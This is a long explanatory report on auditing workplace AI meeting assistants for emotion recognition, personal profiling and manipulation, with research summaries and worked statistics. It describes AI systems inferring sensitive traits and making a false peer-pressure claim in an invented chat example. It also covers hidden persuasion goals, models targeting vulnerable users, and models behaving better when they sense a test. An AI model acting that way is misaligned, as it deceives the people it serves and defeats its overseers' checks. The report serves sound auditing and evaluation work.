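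The summary is the most visible output, but the auditor should also export the stored fields, open the dashboards that managers see, and check the order in which the product lists people or meetings. Budapest Bank's software, for example, presented its guesses about callers' emotions as a ranked list.

The assistant's memory needs a closer reading because a stored fact and a conclusion about a person can look alike. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna et al., 2026) describes a research tool that draws conclusions about people from their ChatGPT histories and shows them the results. In one example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions a recurring fever and a client handoff. The tool records these as observations, then adds the inference "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity score of 84%. Commercial products may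 store such conclusions differently, but a confidence value next to a statement about an employee suggests that the software inferred it. The auditor can also check each memory entry against the script of the staged meeting to find information that nobody stated.

Finally, the auditor should record the calls the product makes to other services during the test. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the web pages of 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked users' prompts word for word.

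### What models can infer from text

Most research on profiling with language models follows *Beyond Memorization*, by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023). They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and location, from each user's comments. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

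The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles, so 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, not with what the users would have said about themselves. They also chose discussion groups where people were likely to reveal personal details. But even after a commercial tool had deleted places, ages, organisations and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

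Later studies used people's conversations with chatbots, which are closer to the data a workplace assistant would hold. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the participants also took a standard personality test. The researchers trained small text classifiers to sort people into three levels of each trait. For extraversion, accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% better than the baseline in relative terms, which would mean 48% accuracy if the baseline were one in three. Desmarais reports that the best accuracy for any trait was 61% and that the classifiers performed poorly on conscientiousness. These predictions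 are weak evidence about any one person, but an employer that used them to sort 2,000 staff would still be profiling them. Because the researchers trained their own classifiers, the study shows that the text contains clues to personality but doesn't show that a chatbot would pick them up by itself.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well an ordinary open model, Llama-3.3-70B, could infer people's demographics from their ChatGPT histories without further training. They used the complete histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had stated their age and country in a survey, and removed messages in which users described their own demographics. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of real cases it found. On this scale, where 1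 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An auditor who tested it with one invented employee, a 50-year-old woman who asks about software, might well conclude that it couldn't infer age or gender. A profiling test should therefore include invented people who fit the stereotypes and others who don't.

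Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) report the highest count of recovered attributes in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They had one language model play each of 240 people profiled in a US health survey, in conversation with another model acting as a supportive chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and made up to three guesses at each of 21 attributes. In the worst case, it recovered 15 of the 21 from one conversation if any of the three guesses counted, and 11 if only the first did. The averages were about 8.5 and 6.9. Allowing three guesses makes some attributes trivial to recover, such as a distress scale with only three levels.

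In all these studies, the researchers asked for the traits, so the results show only whether a system can infer them. Someone other than the user can also make the request. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its users' location, age and sex. Over 224 conversations with simulated users, it got 59.2% of these right. The HR adviser's edited template in the invented example is similar, because the 2,000 staff see a meeting summary without knowing that someone asked for their attitudes.

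An auditor can't rely on reading a text to judge whether a language model could infer personal attributes from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people short texts and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. The participants did only slightly better than chance.

### Emotion in the voice

General models have relied much more on what people say than on how they say it. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) played models recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with various emotions. From the audio alone, the models picked the right emotion in 16.5% to 34.9% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

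Newer models do well on strong emotions. Luo and colleagues also played their eight models recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in strong anger. Seven of the models detected the anger in 73% to 100% of the recordings, and Muse Spark 1.3 in 21%. The models almost never reported the milder frustration in synthetic voices when the words were neutral, although ten human listeners classified excerpts of those voices correctly in 65.3% of their judgements. When the words also expressed frustration, the frustrated voice did make the models report it more often. Arguments in meetings usually involve both frustrated words and frustrated voices, so a test that uses only neutral words may underestimate what the assistant detects in practice.

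Emotion is even harder to recognize in real speech than in acted speech. In the clinical calls that Michael and colleagues studied, about 59% of patients' replies were one or two words long, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted dialogue. Two patients answered "Some of the time" to similar questions, and the annotators heard frustration in only one of the replies. Even after the researchers matched the two collections for length, three models scored an average of 8.1 points lower on the real calls (95% interval 0.8 to 15.6). Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, did slightly worse with the audio than with the transcript, even when prompted to pay attention to delivery.

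Results also depend on whether the model judges recordings singly or in pairs. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested models on conversations that had the same words in all but the last turn and differed in the speaker's vocal emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 52.1% of the time when it judged one conversation at a time, and 80.6% when it judged two together. An auditor testing whether a model can detect anger should therefore also play it two recordings and ask which speaker sounds angrier. This comparison is realistic because an assistant that hears a whole meeting can compare each speaker with the others.

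### Emotion in faces

If the employer lets the assistant process video, the auditor also has to test for inferences from faces, and published scores are a poor guide to what a model can do. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four general models identified the right expression more than 60% of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so less than 25% of the time. It attributes most of those two models' errors to blurry images. But in *Facial-R1* (2025), GPT-4o scored between 48.9% and 64.2% on four image datasets, two of which the other benchmark also draws on. An auditor who read only the first result might wrongly rule out GPT-4o as a source of emotion inferences.

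*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser et al., 2026) shows how much an emotion recognition score can depend on the test method. It re-examines a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The original conclusion was that general models were, on average, no more reliable than random guessing. However, one of the benchmark's prompts required exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that detected only three had to add 22 others.

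Hallmen's team asked 11 open models one yes-or-no question for each emotion and recorded the probability that each model gave to "yes". They measured agreement with the experts on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, the models' average rose from 0.425 with written ratings to 0.553 with probabilities. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468. The gain was small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed expressions, so the result may not carry over fully to faces on a video call. Still, it shows that the same model can pass or fail depending on how the tester asks.

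### Refusals and poor accuracy

Developers can train a model to refuse requests for personal inferences, but such refusals were rare in 2023. When Staab and colleagues asked models outright for personal attributes, the models refused between 0% and 10.7% of the prompts, depending on the developer. Google's models refused most often, but many of their refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

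A model that refuses one request to infer something about a person may still make the same inference in response to another. For example, it might decline to say whether an employee was angry but, when asked how her manager should approach her tomorrow, advise giving her time to calm down. The auditor should therefore also use indirect questions, forced choices and requests that look like ordinary work.

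The same caution applies when a supplier cites the model developer's system card, which describes how the developer tested the model and what it restricted. A high refusal rate in the card reflects how the model handles direct requests. It doesn't cover the meeting assistant's own instructions or a separate speech-analysis module that never receives a request in words.

**Poor accuracy is no defence.** The EU's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work sets no minimum accuracy. If the assistant labels a calm employee "frustrated", it has still inferred an emotion, and her manager may act on it. A supplier might have some grounds to argue that an unexplained score with no connection to anyone's mood infers nothing, but that argument would have little force for a field called "mood". Under the GDPR, poor accuracy tends to count against a company, as it did for Budapest Bank.

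A paired-input test can also miss emotion recognition that is inaccurate. If the assistant's mood score is mostly noise, it will vary about as much between two calm recordings as between a calm and an angry one, so the test will show no effect of tone even though the banned function is running. An auditor who finds a mood field should report it whether or not its value changes when the speaker sounds angry.

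### Two hundred pairs

In the invented example, the employer wants to know whether tone of voice affects the assistant's summaries. Actors record each of 200 short meeting scripts twice, once calmly and once angrily, using the same words. Two reviewers compare the two summaries of each script. They count a difference as substantial only if it changes a decision, a task, the person responsible or the description of someone's attitude. They find substantial differences in 46 of the 200 pairs, or 23%.

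Without controls, the employer might conclude that anger changes almost a quarter of summaries. But the assistant's summaries vary anyway, and no two recordings are identical even when the speaker is calm both times. The employer therefore runs 200 control pairs, with both recordings in the same tone, and their summaries differ in substance in 30 cases, or 15%. Only the excess over the controls can be due to tone:

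excess = 46/200 − 30/200 = 0.23 − 0.15 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

standard error = √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.039

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or about 0.4 to 15.6 points

The standard error measures how much the excess would vary by chance from one such test to the next. The interval barely excludes zero, so tone probably has some effect, but it could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. If 500 of the month's 10,000 meetings included someone who sounded angry, an excess of 8 points would mean 40 altered summaries, with an interval from about 2 to 78.

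This calculation treats the two sets of pairs as independent. If both sets use the same 200 scripts, the employer can estimate the excess more precisely by comparing results script by script. Suppose 12 scripts gave different summaries in both the test and the control pair, 34 only in the test pair and 18 only in the control pair. The excess is still (34 − 18) ÷ 200, or 8 points, but the interval narrows to about 1 to 15 points because scripts that produce unstable summaries in any tone now cancel out.

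Comparing many outputs increases the chance of a false alarm, as testing every day does. With ten independent fields each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

### What to test next

An excess of 8 points does not yet show that the assistant recognises anger, because transcription errors could also cause it. Shouted speech is harder to transcribe, and if the software transcribed an angry speaker's "we can't ship it" as "we can ship it", the summary would change whether or not the assistant recognised anger. The employer can check for this first by repeating the comparison using only the pairs with identical transcripts. If the excess remains, something other than the words is probably affecting the summary.

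A summary that depends on the voice would already be a finding. The employer approved a summariser that works only from the transcript, so such a summary comes from an unapproved function, whether or not that function is legal.

The next step is to record 200 pairs in which both versions are angry. If their summaries also differ in about 46 cases, angry recordings may make the summaries less stable without pushing them in any particular direction. If they differ in only about 30, the assistant treats angry recordings in a consistently different way. Reading the 46 summaries is just as useful. A reviewer might find that the angry versions say a speaker "objected strongly" where the calm versions say "raised a concern", which would suggest the assistant infers speakers' attitudes.

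The auditor can alter a calm recording by a known amount to test whether the assistant is responding to anger or only to a property of the sound, such as loudness. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) joined pairs of real utterances by the same speaker and changed one property in opposite directions, with gaps of 1.5 to 8 semitones in pitch, 3 to 12 decibels in loudness, or a ratio of 1.2 to 2 in speaking rate. If added loudness alone produces the same excess, the assistant may be reacting to volume. That would be emotion recognition under the EU's definition only if the system inferred an emotion from the volume. An excited, happy recording is also a useful comparison because it is loud and fast but not angry.

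The employer should then repeat the main test with new scripts, deciding beforehand what counts as a difference. By the usual formula for comparing two shares, it needs about 370 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point excess. Another 200 of each would give only slightly more than a 50% chance.

The March trial needs a simpler use of the pairs, to test whether the "engagement" score comes from the speakers' voices or their words. If the score changes much more with tone than between control recordings, the software is using the voice, and the EU ban becomes relevant. If it doesn't, the score may come from the words, or the software may use the voice in a way that doesn't respond to anger.

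### Where paired tests fail

Synthetic voices are cheap and keep the words constant, but they may not convey the intended emotion. Luo and colleagues asked their synthesiser for a "strongly frustrated and impatient" speaker, but dedicated emotion-recognition software rated 82% of the recordings as most likely neutral. If the meeting assistant did not react to such voices, that would be weak evidence of how it responds to a furious colleague. A test that finds nothing should therefore include some recordings of unmistakable anger, to show that it could have detected a response. Actors convey emotion better than synthesisers, but they often exaggerate, and the results from clinical calls suggest that models perform worse on real speech.

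The overall result can hide an effect confined to one **accent or language**. Suppose the 200 pairs cover ten accents, with 20 pairs each, and the assistant reacts to tone in only one accent, with an excess of 40 points. That adds eight altered summaries and raises the overall excess by four points, which a test of this size would probably miss. The employer should use the languages and accents that its staff speak, and record enough pairs to analyse the large groups separately. If the worry is that the assistant guesses people's origins, the employer can test for that by having the same script read in different accents. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) extends the research on tone to speakers' accents and ages.

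**Traits that correlate with wording** can produce a false finding. In the clinical calls, a program that only counted the words in each reply could tell frustrated replies from the others with 57.3% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Actors who improvise an angry version of a meeting will probably choose different words and interrupt more, and the assistant may respond to those differences rather than to the anger. A fixed script keeps the words the same, but the timing can still differ. In Luo's study, the frustrated recording was the shorter one for 234 of the 353 tasks.

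An ordinary test account cannot reach features behind settings. The March trial ran for one team only, so a test from any other team's account would have found no engagement score. Some products show scores only to managers, only under certain licences or only after several meetings. It helps to run the test twice, once with each team's actual settings and once with every optional feature switched on. The first run shows which functions are already running, and the second shows which others someone could turn on with a single click.

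**Legal limits on real people's data** rule out the most realistic test, which is to ask the assistant to rate the mood of staff in last month's recordings, because the assistant would then make the inference that the law forbids. Researchers face similar limits. Michael and colleagues used calls only from patients who had agreed to research, and they cannot share the recordings. Two studies of what models infer from text used invented people, partly to avoid collecting sensitive details from real ones.

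Testing with invented people also distorts the results. Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared their synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found that both revealed about nine attributes. But the level of depression came up in 86% of the synthetic conversations and only 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex was apparent in 25% of the synthetic conversations and 86% of the real ones. A profiling test with invented employees could similarly exaggerate what the assistant learns about health and understate what it learns from passing remarks.

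Having volunteers record scripted meetings is a reasonable compromise. The volunteers should preferably come from outside the company, because employees may not feel free to refuse. For real meetings, the auditor can still search the summaries, fields and memory entries that the assistant has already produced. This requires no new inferences about anyone, but it still involves processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis.

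## Testing for manipulation

A test with paired recordings can show fairly quickly whether a speaker's tone changes a summary. Manipulation is harder to detect because it can build up over several messages and may work on one person but not another.

Suppose the June update in the invented example also gave the meeting assistant a chat window where staff can dispute a summary. An employee writes that she never agreed to take on the budget report. The assistant replies that the report is due on Friday, which is true. When she objects again, it says that all her colleagues have accepted their tasks, which is false. A reviewer who read only the first reply would find nothing wrong. The false claim would also have had no effect on an employee who had just spoken to her colleagues, because she would have ignored it.

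A reviewer who reads the whole conversation still has to tell pressure from argument. Pointing out that the employee wrote last year's budget report would also have been an attempt to change her mind, but it would have given her a reason she could check. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them.

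The EU's ban covers manipulation only if it also distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. In *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025), Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, accepts that small losses to many people can count as significant, but expects likely harm to be hard to prove before anyone has been harmed. Tests of the assistant's replies alone cannot show whether either condition is met.

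### Intention, technique or effect

Which test to use depends on how manipulation is defined, and definitions differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines it as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions.

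The word "deliberately" suggests that manipulation requires intention, and there is a good argument for this requirement because it excludes mistakes. If the assistant misheard "I can't do it" as "I can do it" and so recorded that the employee had accepted the report, it gave her false information, but it would be odd to say that anyone had manipulated her.

A model can learn to manipulate people without any developer or customer wanting it to. For example, a model trained on user ratings can learn to press the people who give in easily. A definition of manipulation that required a person's intention would exclude this case, which is one of the main things an auditor is looking for. The auditor could instead ask whether the model itself behaves as if it had a goal, for example by moving from deadlines to flattery to peer pressure until the user gives in. But a model that only repeats phrases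 that once earned good ratings could produce the same transcript.

According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply even if the operator did not intend to manipulate anyone, but it still requires a manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique as well as an effect on the person. Requiring a technique seems right, since a definition based on effect alone would cover an accurate storm warning that persuades someone to stay at home.

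Akbulut and colleagues treat a manipulative technique as harmful even when it fails, because it disregards a person's right to make up their own mind. Developers can also observe techniques before release, when there are no customers to harm. An auditor looking for unapproved functions can likewise report a technique whether or not it works. The employer never approved an assistant that pressures its staff, so an instruction to pressure them is a finding, as is a pattern of pressure in the assistant's replies. The auditor needs evidence of an effect only to judge whether the function is also prohibited.

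### Scripted prompts

The cheapest design sends a model a fixed set of prompts and has a person or another model grade the replies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, did this for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote example prompts by hand, had language models generate more, and ended up with 660 in six categories:

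- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or fostering a false sense of friendship
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphisation, or posing as a person
- harmful generation, such as an essay recommending starvation diets
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

Fourteen models answered every prompt once, and three of them also graded all 9,240 replies, including their own. On average, the graders found a dark pattern in 48% of the replies, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

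The prompts were written to provoke dark patterns, so these rates do not show that half of a chatbot's everyday replies are manipulative. The rates also count harmful essays that the user asked for, which do not manipulate the user. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test did not include the private system prompts of commercial products. The sneaking category is the most useful for the meeting assistant, because a summary that reports silence as agreement changes the meaning of what happened.

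**How far to trust the grader.** Three people labelled 1,680 examples, and Kran's team compared the grader models with them. Simple agreement looks good, at 86% to 89%, but it can mislead when a behaviour is rare. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about sycophancy in 89% of cases. But sycophancy was so rare that two graders who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.27. Overall, the three graders had kappas of 0.70 to 0.75.

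Kappa still doesn't show whether a grader's mistakes are misses or false alarms. The miss rates in the table below come from the share of human-flagged cases that each grader also flagged. The false-alarm rates are approximate and come from the other published agreement figures.

| Grader in DarkBench | Misses, all categories | False alarms, all categories | Misses, sycophancy | False alarms, sneaking |
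|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 6% | 57% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 16% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 20% | 13% | 50% |

GPT-4o misses little as a grader, but it flagged about half of the rewrites that people considered faithful. The choice of grader also changes the headline result. In a second set of annotations in the paper's appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate of dark patterns is 16% instead of 30%.

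Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. For *AI Watchdog* (2026), two researchers judged 150 chatbot replies, 51 of which followed a script that called for a dark pattern. Each researcher confirmed the dark pattern in 45 of those 51, but both confirmed it in only 40. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), agreement among three raters had a kappa of 0.63 on whether a model policed the user's tone, but 0.11 on sycophancy. The raters often noticed the flattery but disagreed about how much was excessive.

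An employer will get more reliable grades from a narrow question, such as "Does the reply claim that colleagues have accepted tasks when the transcript does not show it?", than from "Is the reply manipulative?" In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a newer benchmark, annotators only had to decide whether a reply committed one named violation. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the grader model agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71).

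### Simulated users

A single prompt and reply cannot reveal pressure that builds over a conversation, so longer tests use one model to play the user and usually another to grade the exchange. Anthropic released a free tool for such tests, Petri, in October 2025. The tester writes a short instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools the model can call. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. Using 111 instructions, Anthropic elicited deception, cooperation with misuse and other behaviours across 14 leading models. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

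For the chat window, a tester could instruct the auditor model to play an employee who never accepted a task and objects three times, a little less firmly each time. Petri tests models rather than finished products, so the supplier would have to run it with the assistant's own system prompt. The employer could have people or a script hold the same conversations in the real chat window.

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes to make the conversations more realistic. The simulated user also has to be believable. To choose one, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tried six models in ten scenarios and had five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rate how realistically each behaved. It then used the same simulator and settings for every model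 it tested. Otherwise, a difference between two chatbots could have come from their simulated users.

*CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models over several turns, using GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. Any blind spots GPT-4o has therefore affect both the conversations and the verdicts. For example, if GPT-4o doesn't react to a certain kind of flattery when playing the user, it may also fail to flag that flattery when judging.

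**Vulnerable users.** A test with average users can miss a system that manipulates only a few people, such as the model that learned in simulations to target 2% of its users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) shows how to create simulated vulnerable users. The researchers collected 40 published sources, including court filings and clinical case reports, on people whose delusions began or deepened while they were talking to chatbots. They used these sources to write profiles of 30 fictional users aged 17 to 68, and a co-author trained in clinical psychology checked that each was plausible.

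For the meeting assistant, the equivalents might be a new employee on probation, someone who has mentioned debts, and someone who struggles with the language of the meetings. Each needs a counterpart who writes the same messages but doesn't have the vulnerability, as in the airline voucher study by Jiang and colleagues. Comparing the two shows whether the assistant puts more pressure on the vulnerable person.

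Simulated conversations can still give the wrong rate of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real people, probably because real people write differently. Simulations are therefore good for discovering that the assistant uses peer pressure at all, but they give a poor estimate of how many of the 2,000 staff have encountered it.

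### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a grader's error rates are known, the employer can correct for them. In an invented example, the employer collects 2,000 replies from test conversations in the chat window, and a grader model flags 160 of them as manipulative, so the observed rate, q, is 8%. People have also labelled a separate set of replies. The grader missed 40 of the 200 they labelled manipulative, a miss rate m of 20%, and flagged 20 of the 400 they labelled harmless, a false-alarm rate f of 5%.

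The observed rate is a mixture of manipulative replies that the grader caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. If p is the true rate:

q = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) ÷ (1 − m − f) = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.04

The estimated true rate is 4%, half the observed one. About 64 of the 160 flags are genuine and 96 are false alarms.

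The estimate is uncertain because q, m and f all come from samples. With n replies tested, n₁ labelled manipulative and n₂ labelled harmless, the standard error is approximately:

√[q(1 − q)/n + p² × m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₂] ÷ (1 − m − f) ≈ 0.016

The 95% interval is 4% ± 1.96 × 1.6 points, or about 0.8% to 7.2%. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because it was estimated from only 400 harmless replies. Labelling 4,000 would narrow the interval to about 2.2% to 5.8%. Grading ten times as many test replies instead would take less human effort but would narrow it only to about 1.2% to 6.8%.

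The formula gives a negative number if the grader flags fewer replies than its false-alarm rate predicts, as it would have if it had flagged only 4% of them. In that case, the employer should report an estimate of zero with an upper limit, and should not conclude that the assistant never manipulates anyone.

A worse problem is that error rates measured on one set of replies may not hold for another. If the grader's false-alarm rate in these conversations were 7%, the same 160 flags would imply a true rate of only 1.4%. The labeled replies should therefore come from the same kind of conversation, preferably from the same test. Replies within one conversation also resemble each other, so 2,000 replies from 200 conversations contain less information than the formula assumes. The usual remedy is to recalculate the estimate many times from random selections of whole conversations and see how much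 it varies.

### Experiments with people

A corrected rate measures how often the assistant uses a technique, but not whether the technique works on anyone. Akbulut and colleagues provide the strongest evidence from 2026 on both questions, because they measured frequency and effectiveness separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The model also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques in half of these chats, and not to deceive or invent facts in the other half. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving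 up part of their bonus.

A grader model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure matters more for capability creep, because a supplier could easily write a sales target into a system prompt without asking for manipulation.

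The effects did not follow the same pattern:

| Topic | Model told to manipulate, compared with cards | Model with only a hidden goal, compared with cards | Difference between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more opinions | Changed more opinions | None detected |
| Investments | Changed more opinions and led more people to stake money | The same | Only in strengthening views people already held |
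| Supplements | Made more people switch sides | No more switching, and strengthened fewer views | The manipulative model made more people switch sides |

More than tripling the number of manipulative replies therefore made no detectable difference to opinions on policy. Some cues may even backfire, since opinions changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They changed more in conversations where the model disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

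The study is a limited guide to other products. It covers one model, tested by the company that makes it, and the stakes were deliberately small. Because the comparison group read cards, the measured effect includes everything a one-sided conversation does, such as honest argument. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an employer with staff in several countries could not rely on a trial in just one.

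**How strongly models persuade.** *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. It moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

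The models were instructed to persuade by giving information, and the amount they gave seems to explain most of their advantage. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When restricted to human speed and message length, a model made about 12 and did no better than the debaters.

Persuading people with many facts is legitimate if the facts are true. But false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied. An honest assistant and a dishonest one could therefore produce the same change in opinion, so someone has to check the claims in the transcripts to tell them apart.

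**User ratings are poor evidence of whether a model manipulates people.** *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) found that people rated a model that argued for a conspiracy theory higher than one that argued against it, and considered it more informative and more collaborative. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a model. A model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when they were never told the right answers, and 21% of the time when they were told after each conversation.

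A lack of complaints about the meeting assistant is therefore weak evidence that it treats staff fairly. The employer could strengthen that evidence by giving staff the feedback they lack, such as a link from each recorded commitment to the moment in the transcript where the person made it.

If concealment is part of what makes influence manipulative, telling people about it might weaken the effect, but the evidence is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model talked people out of conspiracy beliefs about as well when they knew it would try to persuade them as when they didn't. The effect depended on facts and counterarguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure did reduce persuasion on British policy questions. One version of its notice showed people the chatbot's exact instructions, which are much more specific than a general warning. An auditor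 could similarly compare volunteers who see an assistant's instructions with volunteers who don't. If the assistant's influence largely disappears when people can read its instructions, it probably depended on their not knowing them.

### Covert influence with a small effect

In most of these experiments, people discussed a topic that the researchers had chosen. A function that a product acquires without approval would work more like the chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Some of the study's 3,160 participants used this chatbot for eight weeks. It argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

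Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the strong effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

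For someone searching a product, the same result is less reassuring. The covert function existed and ran for eight weeks, yet it left almost no trace in what people believed. To detect a shift of d standard deviations between two equal groups, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm level, a simple comparison needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. That is about 120 people for the open conversation and about 13,600 for the covert argument. The employer has 2,000 staff. If half of them used the chat window and half did not, the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be about 0.125 standard deviations, nearly four times the covert effect. Asking people the same questions before and after would help, but probably not enough. The absence of a measurable effect on staff therefore cannot rule out a covert function.

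A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. A one-point average change on a yes-or-no question could mean that one person in a hundred reversed their answer. If those people were in debt or on probation, the harm to each could be significant despite the small average.

People's political opinions may also be harder to shift than decisions they are asking for help with. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen the worse option, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that share to 56%. An assistant that advises staff on whether to accept a settlement deserves more concern than one that occasionally comments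 on economic policy.

The strength of the influence also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The employer will usually learn more from the assistant's instructions and transcripts than from staff opinions. In the eight-week experiment, anyone reading the chatbot's replies on the economic policy could have seen that it always took the other side. The employer can check each statement the assistant makes about colleagues in the chat window against the meeting recordings. If the assistant falsely claims in dozens of conversations that everyone has accepted their tasks, the employer has found the function, even if no employee gave in.

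## Examining the model's internals

When external tests are inconclusive, someone with access to the model's weights can examine what happens inside it. Usually only the developer's staff have this access, though an outside auditor can sometimes get it by special arrangement. The employer in the meeting assistant example doesn't have it, and neither does a supplier that rents its language model from another company.

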